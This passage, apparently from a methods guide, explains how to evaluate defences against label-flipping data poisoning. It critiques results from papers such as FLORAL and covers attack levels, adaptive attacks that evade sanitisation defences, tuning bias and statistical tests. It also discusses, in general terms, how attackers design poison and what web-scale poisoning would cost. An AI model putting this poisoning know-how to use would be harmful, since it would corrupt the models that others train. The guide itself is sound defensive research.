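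These percentages also do not transfer directly to Moon or IMDB. MNIST has ten classes, so random false labels for one digit are spread across the other nine. At a poisoned fraction of 20%, each wrong class gets only about 2% of that digit's images. Moon and IMDB have two classes, so every mislabelled example from one class gets the other class's label.

The damage on IMDB also depended on the model. Flipping 40% of the labels lowered fine-tuned RoBERTa's accuracy from 91.1% to 77.2%, but an undefended SVM's only from 91.1% to 85.8%. The SVM classified each review from its embedding, a list of 768 numbers that RoBERTa computes from the text. The paper's description suggests that Bal and colleagues computed these embeddings with the RoBERTa model they had fine-tuned on the correct labels. If so, the SVM benefited from correct labels that a real defender would not have, and its 5-point loss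 understates the damage.

### Choose the levels

Every series should include a poisoned fraction of zero, to show how much each defence reduces performance when there is no attack. The other levels should be close together wherever the curves of two methods might cross. Bal and colleagues tested IMDB at 0%, 10%, 25%, 30%, 35% and 40%. These levels cover heavy poisoning in detail but include nothing between 0% and 10%. If a defence started to help at 4%, the results would show only that it started to help somewhere below 10%.

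One option is to begin with a coarse series of attack strengths, such as 0%, 5%, 10% and 25%. If a defence trails the undefended baseline at 5% and leads at 10%, the experimenter can add 6%, 7%, 8% and 9%. On Moon, each of these steps poisons five more labels. The finer series should use new training sets, because the change in lead may have happened by chance in the original ones.

The series should also cover the fractions an attacker could plausibly reach. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) examined which fractions are plausible in federated learning, where many devices or organisations, called clients, train a shared model and send a server their model updates instead of their data. Researchers studying attacks had assumed that an attacker could control up to 25% of the clients. Gboard, Google's keyboard app, has about a billion installations,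 so 25% would mean 250 million devices.

Shejwalkar and colleagues considered much lower rates practical, about 0.1% of clients for attackers who poison data and 0.01% for attackers who manipulate the model updates directly. When 0.1% of clients poisoned their data and there was no defence, accuracy fell by 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1 points on three benchmarks.

These rates are shares of clients, not labels. A malicious client could contribute more data than an honest one, which is why Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting each client's data was an effective defence. If all clients had equally many labels and the malicious ones flipped all of theirs, 0.1% of clients would mean 0.1% of labels. In the IMDB training set, that is 20 labels, while the fewest Bal and colleagues poisoned was 2,000. In Moon's training set of 500 points, it is half a label, so the set is too small to represent this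 attacker.

Newer estimates vary with the setting. The survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of images and captions from the web, for about $60. That would be about 40,000 items, though the attacker would be changing web content, not flipping labels. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026), Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues argue that an attacker could realistically poison a large share of the data from industrial sensors. Often only a few suppliers make the devices, so many share the same weakness, and compromising more of them takes little extra effort.

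An experimenter can estimate the range from how the labels are collected. If five annotators each label a fifth of the data, one dishonest annotator can poison up to 20%, so levels of 0%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20% would make sense. For an app with millions of users, 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% would be more useful, with a training set large enough that 0.01% is more than a handful of labels. Higher levels can still serve as stress tests if the paper describes them that way.

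### Why old attacks can flatter a defence

In all these methods, the attacker ignores the defence, whereas in an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the defence to design the poison. A defence can do well against every older attack and still fail against an adaptive one.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) showed this in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, using five defences that remove unusual-looking training points. None of the existing attacks they tested could evade these defences. They then designed attacks to make each poisoned point look normal. With 3% poisoned data added, these attacks raised the error of a linear SVM from 3% to 24% on spam emails and from 12% to 29% on IMDB, despite the defences. They warn that testing only against basic attacks may give a false sense of security.

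Their attacker adds whole new examples. An attacker who can only flip labels has fewer ways to disguise the poison, and so might do less damage. But the objection still applies, because a defence that stops attackers who make no effort to hide may still fail against those who do. Paudice and colleagues left attackers who try to avoid detection for future work.

An attacker may not need to know which defence is in use. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues studied regression, in which a model predicts a number instead of a class. Their attacker accepted doing less damage for a lower risk of detection, and did not target any particular defence. The existing defences failed to stop this attack, and some left the model less accurate than it would have been with no defence.

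Old attacks can also favour a defence designed with them in mind. Paudice and colleagues proposed LFA and their relabelling defence in the same paper. They expected aggressive attacks such as LFA to flip points far from the boundary, which is where relabelling works best. Bal and colleagues gave FLORAL a similar advantage on MNIST by poisoning the data with the same rule for choosing flips that FLORAL uses to simulate attacks during training.

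Bal and colleagues also tested FLORAL against alfa, alfa-tilt and LFA, which come from other researchers, but none adapts to FLORAL. They acknowledge that its "efficacy may vary under different attack scenarios". Their robust accuracy figures were therefore measured against attackers who ignore the defence, and a better-informed attacker could push them lower.

A fuller test would add an adaptive attack for each defence, with the same limit on the number of flips. The attacker would choose flips to damage the defended model rather than the undefended one. If the adaptive attack does less damage to the defended model than an older attack, the search for flips was probably poor, and the result is weak evidence that the defence works. The most cautious figure to report is the defence's lowest accuracy under any of the attacks. These results need their own table because each defence faces a different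 set of flipped labels.

### Build the files in the right order

For the main comparison, every defence should face exactly the same false labels. The following order of work makes that possible:

1. Split the data into training and test parts, plus a validation part if the attack or the tuning needs one.
2. Choose and flip labels only in the training part. Khan and Abusaqer did this and left their test set clean. If 10% of the test labels were false, even a perfect classifier would score only 90%.
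3. Save the positions of the flipped labels, the original labels, the attack's settings and the random seed. Confirm the number of flips and count those in each class.
4. Train the undefended model on each file and record the damage.
5. Give every defence the same files, but not the list of flipped positions.

Any model used to choose which labels to flip should also be trained only on the training part, unless the experimenter wants an attacker who knows the test set. If the defended classifier uses embeddings from a model trained on labels, that model has to be trained on the poisoned labels too. Otherwise correct labels can leak into the experiment, as may have happened with IMDB.

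After training, an experimenter can also use the saved positions to count how many false labels a defence corrected and how many correct labels it changed.

Where possible, the labels flipped at a higher level should include all those flipped at lower levels. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) describes an experiment that did not do this. Ten clients trained an image classifier, and the experimenters drew a new set of malicious clients at each level. Clients 4, 5 and 8 were malicious at 30%, and clients 0, 1, 2, 8 and 9 were malicious at 50%. Moving from 30% to 50% therefore added attackers but also replaced two of the original three. If those two held especially influential data, accuracy could rise even though there were more attackers.

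For random flips, the experimenter can avoid this by shuffling the training points once and flipping the first 5%, 10% or 25% of the list. Attacks that rank points by distance or gradient can flip from the top of the ranking in the same way, and LFA produces such a list because it adds one flip at a time. Alfa and alfa-tilt choose the whole set for a given number of flips, so the set chosen at 10% may not contain the set chosen at 5%. Forcing the larger set to contain the smaller one could weaken these attacks, so it is better to leave the sets as they are and average the results over several splits.

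On the Moon dataset, four attacks at five poisoning levels and five splits would produce 100 poisoned files, plus five clean files shared by all the attacks. Training each defence on the same files lets the experimenter compare two defences run by run, which makes small differences easier to judge.

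## Choose baselines, tuning rules and measures

A comparison can be unfair even if every defence gets the same poisoned files, because one defence may run on a better model than the others or the experimenter may have tried more settings for it. The choice of measure can also hide a defence's failures.

### Start with the same model, undefended

The first comparison should be with an undefended baseline. If the defended and undefended models differ by more than chance, the defence is the reason. Bal and colleagues trained a plain SVM as this baseline, using FLORAL's own procedure and leaving out only the simulated flips.

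The FLORAL paper's most prominent result on IMDB compares FLORAL with fine-tuned RoBERTa. With 40% of the labels poisoned, RoBERTa ended at 77.17% accuracy. FLORAL, which classifies reviews from RoBERTa's embeddings, ended at 86.36%, a gain of 9.19 percentage points. But a plain SVM using the same embeddings ended at 85.84%, so it achieved 8.67 of those points, or about 94% of the gain, without FLORAL.

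The same split is possible at every poisoned fraction, using accuracy at the end of training.

| Poisoned fraction | RoBERTa | Plain SVM | FLORAL | SVM's gain over RoBERTa | FLORAL's further gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90.31% | 90.39% | 90.39% | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 86.12% | 88.86% | 88.96% | 2.74 | 0.10 |
| 30% | 83.57% | 87.92% | 88.01% | 4.35 | 0.09 |
| 35% | 80.53% | 86.60% | 87.13% | 6.07 | 0.53 |
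| 40% | 77.17% | 85.84% | 86.36% | 8.67 | 0.52 |

FLORAL itself added about half a point at the two highest levels and a tenth of a point or less at the others.

Even the SVM's gain over RoBERTa may not be due to the SVM. The embeddings may come from a RoBERTa model trained on correct labels, though Bal and colleagues leave this unclear. If so, the SVM and FLORAL both had an advantage over the RoBERTa baseline, and comparing either with it would be unfair. Comparing FLORAL with the SVM would still be fair, because they use the same embeddings.

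An experimenter could avoid the problem by taking the embeddings from RoBERTa before any fine-tuning, when it has seen no review labels at all.

The undefended baseline also needs its own tuning, since a low C can act as a simple defence. On IMDB, the paper lists only one value of C, 10, and one value of gamma. A lower C might have helped the plain SVM close some of the half-point gap, or it might have helped FLORAL too, but it isn't possible to tell from the published results.

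### A baseline that fails before the attack

Bal and colleagues also compare FLORAL with randomised smoothing, which in effect trains many classifiers on randomly relabelled copies of the data and takes a majority vote. If the vote is clear enough, a certain number of label flips provably could not have changed the prediction.

The version in this comparison uses a linear classifier, which can only divide Moon's two-dimensional points with a straight line. The two classes form interlocking crescents, so no straight line can separate them, but FLORAL's RBF kernel can follow the curve. The table gives the best of the three smoothing settings.

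| Moon, poisoned fraction | Randomised smoothing | FLORAL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55.2% | 96.3% |
| 10% | 54.0% | 95.4% |
| 25% | 52.0% | 77.6% |

With no poisoning, the smoothing classifier scored 55.7%, little better than guessing, so nearly all of its shortfall at 5% poisoning existed before the attack. The comparison mixes the quality of the defence with the model's capacity, or the range of patterns it can learn. Bal and colleagues acknowledge that the simpler classifier has trouble with complex patterns. Unsuitable settings may also have contributed, because even a straight line can usually put most points from two such crescents on the correct side.

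Their comparison on MNIST, restricted to the digits 1 and 7, is more informative. The best smoothing setting scored 97.3% on clean data, close to FLORAL's 99.1%. With 25% of the labels poisoned, it fell to 70.6% and FLORAL fell to 83.0%. An experimenter would still need to test the same linear classifier without smoothing to find out what smoothing contributes.

FLORAL's figures in the Moon table match its peak accuracies under the alfa attack, not the peaks of 96.6%, 92.4% and 80.1% in the paper's main results. Bal and colleagues do not specify which attack the smoothing classifier faced. If it was the far-from-boundary attack used in the main results, the two methods trained on different false labels. In the MNIST table, by contrast, FLORAL's figures are its accuracies at the end of training. Experimenters should name the attack in each results table and state when during training they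 measured accuracy.

### Decide what the defender may know

A real defender has the labels they received, some idea of where those labels came from and perhaps a few hundred that a trusted person has checked. They don't know the poisoned fraction, but Bal and colleagues used it to set LN-SVM, Curie and the relabelling defence, to make each as strong as possible. However, a setting that matches the poisoned fraction is not necessarily the most accurate one. Each of these defences was also tested with only one such setting per poisoning level, while FLORAL's Moon result was the best of five.

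Extra attempts raise the reported score even when no setting is better than the others. Suppose that n settings have the same true accuracy, a, and that each measured accuracy includes independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The expected score of the best one is

a + s · mₙ,

where mₙ is the average of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. This is 0 for one setting, 0.56 for two, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. If the true accuracy is 85% and s is one percentage point, the best of five equally good settings will score 86.2% on average. A rival with the same true accuracy and only one setting will average 85%, so the winner's lead of 1.2 points comes entirely from selection.

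FLORAL may have had more than five attempts. For Moon, Bal and colleagues list four learning rates and two schedules for lowering the rate. They describe both choices as "optimized" but don't say which data they used to make them. With five values of k, that makes 40 combinations. If test accuracy guided every choice and all 40 combinations were equally good, the expected bias would be 2.16 standard deviations.

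The real bias is probably smaller, because settings tested on the same data tend to do well or badly together. If their scores have correlation r, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − r), so a correlation of 0.75 halves it. The bias also shrinks when one setting is much better than the rest, since that setting would score highest without luck.

To avoid the bias, the experimenter should choose settings on validation data and then measure accuracy on test data that played no part in the choice. Each defence should get the same number of attempts, and so should the undefended baseline. The information available to the defender should also be the same for every method. Three versions of the experiment are useful:

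| What the defender has | How to choose the settings | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|
| The true poisoned fraction | Tune each method separately for each level | How well the method could do with ideal information |
| A small set of checked labels | Tune on those labels, without knowing the level | What a defender who can check some labels could achieve |
| Only the labels that arrived | Fix one setting in advance and use it at every level | What happens when the defender has to guess |

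A defence may perform best with ideal information but not when the defender has to guess, so results from the three versions should be ranked separately.

### Tuning on poisoned data

Developers usually choose settings by holding back part of the training data as a validation set. If the attacker changed labels before the split, the validation set will contain some false labels too. For example, if 10% of 25,000 reviews have false labels and the developer randomly holds back 5,000, about 500 of those will have false labels. Bal and colleagues set aside 5,000 IMDB reviews for validation but do not specify whether their labels were correct.

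False validation labels can lead to choosing the wrong setting. Suppose 100 of 1,000 validation labels are false. Setting A resists the attack, while setting B makes the model learn the attacker's pattern, so B can score higher by matching the false labels.

| | Setting A | Setting B |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that match the 900 correct labels | 855 | 855 |
| Predictions that match the 100 false labels | 5 | 90 |
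| Accuracy on the validation labels | 86.0% | 94.5% |
| Accuracy on the true labels | 95.0% | 86.5% |

The developer would choose B, although A is 8.5 points more accurate. Cross-validation, which uses each part of the data in turn as the validation set, has the same problem because every part can contain poisoned examples.

Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023), in *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, tested a small trusted validation set instead. They studied regularisation, which penalises large model weights to limit how closely a model follows its training data. Strong regularisation has a similar effect to a low C in an SVM. The attacker could replace up to 35% of 5,000 training images, and the defender had 500 or 1,000 correctly labelled images for validation. They averaged each result over ten random splits.

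For logistic regression, they compared four ways of setting the penalty:

- With no penalty, the model did well on clean data, but the attack greatly increased its error.
- A penalty tuned on clean data and then held fixed also left the model vulnerable.
- A very strong penalty limited the damage, but the model was less accurate when there was no attack.
- A penalty tuned on the trusted set at each attack strength did about as well as no penalty on clean data, and about as well as the very strong penalty under heavy poisoning.

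The best penalty grew with the poisoned fraction and then levelled off, so no fixed penalty could suit every attack strength. A developer who tuned on clean data would choose one that was too weak.

Holding settings constant affects the baseline as well as the defence. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues conclude that it gives an "overly pessimistic view" of how well ordinary models withstand poisoning. If an experimenter compares a new defence with an ordinary model whose settings are held constant, the defence will seem more useful than it is. A fairer baseline would use the same trusted labels to retune its regularisation at each poisoning level.

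Their attack changed the inputs as well as the labels, so the benefit of a trusted set may differ under label poisoning alone. A larger trusted set did not always help, because the simulated attacker also knew the set and could use it to design better poison. Still, checking 500 labels is practical for many developers and requires no specialised defence.

### Peak accuracy and final accuracy

The FLORAL results have two columns for each method. "Best" is the highest test accuracy at any point during training, and "Last" is the accuracy when training ends. Only someone with correct test labels could tell when to stop at the best point, so a defender without them may have no way of finding the model with the Best accuracy.

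Best accuracy is the highest score a method reaches during training. It tends to be too high because it is picked from many noisy scores, such as those from FLORAL's 500 training rounds on the Moon dataset. This inflates results more for methods whose accuracy varies a lot during training than for steadier ones.

Choosing between the Best and Last scores can change which method wins. At a poisoned fraction of 10% on IMDB, RoBERTa has the higher Best score (90.48% against FLORAL's 90.39%) but the lower Last score (90.31% against 90.39%). At 25%, FLORAL leads by 2.84 points on Last but only 0.69 on Best, because RoBERTa's accuracy peaked and then fell as training continued.

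On Moon, the choice between Best and Last scores affects how FLORAL compares with the relabelling defence. With 10% of the labels poisoned by alfa, their Best scores, taken at each method's peak, were almost equal at 95.4% for FLORAL and 95.5% for relabelling. Their Last scores, taken at the end of training, were 90.2% and 95.4%.

Last is the better default if the experimenter fixes the number of training rounds in advance. It is also fair to stop when accuracy peaks on a validation set that the defender would have in practice. Best is still useful because a large gap between Last and Best suggests that a better stopping rule could improve the method.

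Comparing the two columns can also reveal mistakes. At 40% poisoning on IMDB, the plain SVM has a Best score of 85.74% and a Last score of 85.84%. One of these figures must be wrong, because the peak accuracy cannot be lower than the final accuracy. If the true final accuracy was 85.74%, the SVM's share of the gain over RoBERTa falls from 94% to 93%, which hardly changes the conclusion.

### Measure accuracy against the right reference

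Besides clean and robust accuracy, an experiment should report the accuracy lost relative to the undefended baseline, A₀(p) − A_D(p), where A₀(p) and A_D(p) are the accuracies of the undefended and defended models when a fraction p of the labels is poisoned. A negative value means that the defence helped. With no attack, the difference shows how much accuracy the defence loses on clean data. The experiment should also report accuracy per class, the share of test examples from each class that the model classifies correctly.

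A method's drop from its own clean accuracy is a poor substitute for these measures. On Moon, the smoothing classifier's accuracy fell by only 3.7 points as poisoning rose from 0% to 25%, while FLORAL's peak accuracy fell by about 19 points. Judged by that drop, the smoothing classifier would be more robust, although it was barely better than guessing throughout.

Calculating how much of the damage a defence repairs can also help. On IMDB at 40% poisoning, the plain SVM lost 5.29 points compared with clean training, and FLORAL recovered 0.52 of them, or about 10%. This percentage is unreliable when the attack does little damage, because a tiny change in accuracy can then look like a large repair.

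Bal and colleagues also report test loss on IMDB, which they describe as hinge loss, the SVM's penalty for margin violations. Hinge loss depends on the size of a model's scores as well as on its predictions. A correct prediction with a score of 0.5 has a penalty of 0.5, but doubling every score would remove that penalty without changing any predictions. Hinge loss is therefore a weak basis for comparing an SVM with a language model whose scores may be on a different scale.

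All the accuracy measures require correct test labels. Suppose that a share q of the test labels in a two-class problem is false, and that these errors are unrelated to the model's mistakes. A model with a true accuracy of a will then appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q = q + (1 − 2q)a.

The second term on the left counts cases in which the model and the label are both wrong and so agree. If 20% of the test labels are false, models with true accuracies of 95% and 85% will appear to score 77% and 71%. The gap shrinks from ten points to six, so random variation can more easily obscure it.

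When the attacker chooses the false labels, the order can reverse, as it did for settings A and B. A model would then score higher for learning what the attacker wanted. The experimenter can keep the original test labels in a benchmark, but in a real project someone has to check the test labels or get them from a source that the attacker could not reach.

### What overall accuracy misses

Overall accuracy can stay high while a model fails completely on a small class. In *Poisoned Acoustics*, Dahme (2025) trained a small neural network to recognise vehicles from about 9,600 sound recordings made at road junctions in Melbourne. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings and trucks 2.7%, and the rest were trams, buses, motorcycles and bicycles. The attacker relabelled some of the trucks in the training data as cars.

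With 48 flipped labels, about 0.5% of the data, the network classified an average of 95.7% of the test trucks as cars over three training runs. Overall accuracy was 87.6% both before and after the attack.

The attacker flipped a small share of the labels overall but 26% of the trucks' labels, because the training set had only about 182 trucks. An experiment with classes of unequal size should therefore report the poisoned fraction within each class as well as across the whole data set.

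Dahme uses a simple bound to explain why overall accuracy can miss such an attack. Let b be the share of test examples that belong to the attacked class, t the model's accuracy on that class and u its accuracy on the others. Then

overall accuracy = b·t + (1 − b)·u.

If the attack lowers t to t′ and leaves u unchanged, overall accuracy falls by b(t − t′). Since t and t′ lie between 0 and 1, the fall is at most b. Even if the model went from recognising every truck to recognising none, overall accuracy would drop by only 2.7 points. A model that classified every vehicle as a car would have an overall accuracy of 84.4%.

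Dahme defines b as the class's share of the training data, but the bound should use its share of the test data. If the test set had equal numbers of all six classes, misclassifying every truck could lower overall accuracy by up to 16.7 points, which would be hard to miss. The bound also assumes that accuracy on the other classes does not fall, so an attack that lowers accuracy on several classes can reduce overall accuracy by more.

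Some of the study's figures are hard to reconcile. If the network had recognised nearly all the trucks before the attack, losing 95.7% of them should have lowered overall accuracy by about 2.6 points, not zero. The network may have already recognised few trucks, or it may have improved on other vehicles, but Dahme does not report clean accuracy for each class. The strongest attack reportedly flips 192 truck labels, more than the roughly 182 available. The study also covers only one small network and one very small class. The bound holds despite these problems, but the 95.7% figure needs replication.

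Per-class accuracy would reveal this attack. An experimenter can also average the six class accuracies with equal weight, so that a fall from 100% to 4% on trucks lowers the average by 16 points. The number of test examples in each class should appear in the same table as the accuracies. At most about 78 of the 260 trucks were left for testing, so each one changed the truck accuracy by more than a percentage point.

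Per-class results are useful even when the classes are equal in size. On IMDB, an overall accuracy of 80% could mean 80% on both positive and negative reviews, or 100% on one and 60% on the other. Overall accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish a defence that helps both classes from one that favours a single class.

### Report the most vulnerable targets

A targeted attack may affect a single test example, which would barely change even per-class accuracy. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model gives the target the attacker's chosen label. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that an average success rate over random targets hides too much.

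They attacked 100 test images of planes from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. For each image, they tried to make the model predict each of the nine wrong classes, with eight training runs per attempt. The attacker could slightly alter 1% of the training images but left their labels correct. The average success rate was 78.94%, but results varied widely. The attack succeeded in all eight runs for 58.67% of the pairs of image and wrong class, and in less than 40% of runs for another 17.44%.

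Xu and colleagues also looked for a way to predict which targets are vulnerable. They trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often each test image received the correct label during training. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time on the 50 plane images with the most consistently correct predictions, and 93.83% of the time on the 50 with the least consistent predictions.

The difference between easy and hard targets also depended on the attack's strength, so a test with only a strong attack would have missed most of that difference. For images of dogs, attacks that altered 1% of the training data succeeded 98.8% of the time on the easiest targets and 96.3% on the hardest. When they altered 0.1%, the rates were 66.2% and 26.3%.

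Xu and colleagues recommend judging an attack by its success on the targets that are hardest to poison. For a defence, the worst case is the targets that are easiest to poison. Suppose an attack always succeeds on 60 of 100 targets and succeeds half the time on the other 40, for an average of 80%. A defence that protects only those 40 lowers the average to 60% but leaves the 60 most vulnerable targets no safer.

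An experimenter should therefore report the success rate on the most vulnerable targets next to the average, with and without the defence. Ideally, they would choose these targets before testing the defence. Picking the worst ones afterwards would make the defence look worse than it is, because some would have done badly only by chance.

The prediction method needs checking on each data set. It failed on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each. In one test there, the attack succeeded on 65.6% of attempts against the targets predicted to be hardest and 25.0% against those predicted to be easiest. These experiments did not use label flips either. For label poisoning, an experimenter could attack the undefended model first, rank the targets by how often the attack succeeds, and then test the defence on the same targets in new training runs.

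## Choose the number of runs and judge small differences

Using the same poisoned files and tuning budget for every defence makes a comparison fair, but chance still affects each score. The experimenter has to repeat the experiment to find out how large a gap between defences chance alone could produce.

### What changes from run to run

Runs can differ in how the data is split into training and test sets, which labels are flipped, the model's initial weights, and random choices inside the defence, such as which k of the B candidates FLORAL flips.

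Bal and colleagues ran each experiment five times, with a new split and a matching poisoned training set each time. Their SVMs always start with weights of zero, so initialisation adds variation only for the neural networks they tested. The five-run SVM average therefore combines the effects of the split and the flipped labels, and also of FLORAL's internal randomness if each run used a new seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), but it can't separate them. To measure the effect of FLORAL's own randomness, an experimenter can train it several times on the same poisoned training set.

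The data split usually deserves the most attention. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) varied one source of variation at a time on five tasks, with 200 seeds for most sources. Resampling the data caused the most variance. Initialisation generally caused less than half as much as resampling, and hyperparameter tuning caused about as much as initialisation. Averaging up to 100 runs that differed only in initialisation was, at best, about as precise as averaging two runs in which everything varied, including the tuning.

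FLORAL's accuracy tables give five-run means but no measure of spread. On Moon, FLORAL's final accuracy rises from 90.7% to 91.7% as the poisoned fraction goes from 10% to 15%. More false labels should not raise accuracy, so a one-point difference may be noise, although the choice of k at each level could also contribute.

### The interval around a five-run average

If s is the standard deviation of the scores from n independent runs, the 95% interval for the true average is

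mean ± t · s/√n,

where t depends on n. For five runs t is 2.776, so the half-width is 2.776 · s/√5, or about 1.24s. With s at one percentage point, an average of 90% has an interval from 88.8% to 91.2%. Reducing the half-width to half a point takes 18 runs, and reducing it to 0.2 points takes 99.

A comparison involves two uncertain averages. On clean Moon data, the plain SVM ended at 96.8% and FLORAL at 96.6%. If each method's scores had a standard deviation of one point and the runs were independent, the interval for the gap would be 0.2 ± 1.46 points. With 18 runs per method, it would still be 0.2 ± 0.68. An 80% chance of detecting a true 0.2-point gap would require about 390 runs per method.

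The value of s has to come from the experiment itself. *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments* (Knopov and Shvai, 2026) examined 25 versions of a language model on three tasks, where the standard deviations of accuracy were 0.2, 0.5 and 6.1 points. It also examined 1,000 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds, and the worst was about 8 points below the median. Five runs would miss the worst 5% of seeds 77% of the time, so a small sample can make training look more reliable than it is.

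### Compare methods run by run

Some splits are harder than others for every method. If all methods use the same splits and the same label flips, the experimenter can subtract one method's score from another's within each run, which removes the difficulty they share. In this invented example, both defences use the same five poisoned training sets.

| Split | Defence A | Defence B | A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
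| 1 | 88.1% | 87.6% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 90.4% | 90.0% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 86.9% | 86.1% | 0.8 |
| 4 | 91.2% | 90.7% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 89.0% | 88.4% | 0.6 |
| Mean | 89.1% | 88.6% | 0.56 |
| 95% interval | 87.0% to 91.3% | 86.3% to 90.9% | 0.37 to 0.75 |

The separate intervals overlap almost completely, but the interval for the difference is well above zero. The scores vary by nearly two points between splits, while the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.15 points. *Crossing the Validation Crisis* (2026) uses a paired test over 50 seeds because both algorithms train on identical splits, which means their scores are not independent.

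Using the same seed number for two methods pairs their runs only if the seed controls something both methods share, such as the data split or the flipped labels. Knopov and Shvai compared two training methods that both used seeds 42 and 123. The correlation between the methods' scores on individual test images was almost the same when the seeds matched (0.878) as when they didn't (0.876).

Pairing can also make an experiment much cheaper. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends a pilot of about ten seeds to estimate the standard deviation of the paired difference, s_d. The experimenter then chooses Δ, the smallest difference worth detecting. For an 80% chance of detecting it with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the usual approximation is

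n ≈ 7.85 · (s_d/Δ)².

If s_d is 0.3 points and Δ is 0.2, this gives 18 pairs, or about 20 after correcting for the small sample. The unpaired version needed about 390 runs per method.

### What five wins out of five can prove

Defence A did better on all five splits, and a paired t-test gives a p-value of about 0.001. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the defences were equally good. But the t-test assumes that the differences follow a normal distribution, and five differences are too few to confirm this.

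The sign test avoids that assumption by counting only wins and losses. If the methods are equal, each has a 50% chance of winning any given split, so the probability that one of them wins all five is

2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625.

With five pairs, a two-sided sign test can never reach p < 0.05, because even if one defence wins every pair, p is 0.0625. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also ranks the differences by size, has the same minimum. Six pairs lower it to 0.031. An experimenter who plans to use either test should therefore make at least six runs, and preferably more, since with six a single loss would rule out significance.

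Five wins are also too few to estimate precisely how often A would win on new splits. The exact 95% interval for its win rate runs from 48% to 100%. Bouthillier and colleagues suggest calling a method better only if it wins often enough, with 75% as a reasonable threshold. They estimate the interval by bootstrapping, or resampling the observed runs with replacement. With five wins out of five, every resample would contain only wins, so the bootstrap would wrongly show no uncertainty.

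### Runs that share data

The formulas so far assume independent runs, but repeated splits of one data set reuse many of the same examples. On IMDB, Bal and colleagues drew 20,000 training reviews from the same 25,000 each time, so any two training sets share about 16,000 reviews. Five such runs vary less than five runs on newly collected reviews would.

If the scores have variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

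σ²/n + ((n − 1)/n) · ρσ².

More runs shrink the first term but not the second. The observed spread also understates σ², because correlated scores lie closer together. Nadeau and Bengio proposed a correction for repeated random splits, which replaces the usual s²/n with

(1/n + n_test/n_train) · s².

Here s is the standard deviation of the paired differences, and n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. With five runs and an 80/20 split, the factor rises from 0.20 to 0.45, which makes the interval 1.5 times as wide. The interval for defences A and B would become 0.28 to 0.84. Even with unlimited runs, the factor would not fall below 0.25.

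The correction is a rough approximation because it assumes a correlation of n_test/(n_test + n_train) instead of measuring one. It works best when the training set is much larger than the test set. It would suit Moon poorly because 500 of the 2,000 points are for training and up to 1,500 remain for testing. But Moon is synthetic, so the experimenter can avoid the problem by generating new training and test points for every run.

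### Error from a finite test set

A test set is also a sample. If a model has true accuracy a, its measured accuracy on m independent test examples has a standard error of √(a(1 − a)/m). For 86% accuracy on IMDB's 25,000 test reviews, the standard error is 0.22 percentage points. On 1,000 reviews it would be 1.1 points.

When two methods classify the same reviews, only the reviews that exactly one of them gets right affect the gap in accuracy. If these make up a share d of the m test reviews and the gap is small, its standard error is about √(d/m). With d at 2% and 25,000 reviews, that is 0.09 points, so the choice of test reviews could explain a 0.1-point gap but not a half-point gap.

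This error needs to be added only if every run uses the same test set. In that case s leaves it out, and more training runs cannot reduce it. If every run has new test examples, s already includes the error, and adding it would count it twice. One of Knopov and Shvai's language tasks had 872 test sentences, and its test-set error was about 0.9 points, while the standard deviation between runs was only 0.5. Training more models on that task would show precisely which method is better on those 872 sentences, but not whether it would be better on others.

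### A gap that is not significant

Bal and colleagues describe FLORAL's clean accuracy on Moon as "on par" with the plain SVM's. A non-significant 0.2-point gap would only weakly support that description, because an experiment with few runs can miss a real difference.

Knopov and Shvai recommend an equivalence test instead. The experimenter decides in advance how large a difference would matter, for example half a point, and calls the methods equivalent only if the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −0.5 and +0.5. The interval is 90% because the test combines two one-sided tests at 5%. If s is one point and the methods are truly equal, about 70 unpaired runs per method give an 80% chance of passing. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about five pairs are enough.

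Knopov and Shvai developed this approach after an earlier experiment with two runs per method failed to establish equivalence. They calculate that the experiment had about a 3% chance of succeeding and would have needed 12 runs per method for an 80% chance.

They suggest a pilot of four to six runs to estimate the spread, and at least five runs in the main experiment. But when they simulated this procedure on the 1,000 image classifiers, two-thirds of the five-run pilots led to a main experiment that was too small. Small samples often underestimate the spread, so planning with a value above the pilot's estimate is safer.

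### Many comparisons in one table

The main Moon table compares FLORAL with seven rivals at six poisoning levels, including zero, which makes 42 comparisons. If all eight methods were equally accurate and the experimenter tested each comparison at the 5% level, about two would be significant by chance. The probability of at least one false result would be 88% if the comparisons were independent. They are not, because FLORAL appears in all of them, but this doesn't change the expected number. Picking the best k after seeing the scores would add more false wins for FLORAL.

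The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0012 for 42. A sign test would need at least 11 pairs to reach that. The Holm correction is less strict. It divides 5% by 42 only for the smallest p-value, by 41 for the next smallest, and so on until a p-value is above its threshold. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) applies the Holm correction separately within seven groups of related tests, the largest of which has 150.

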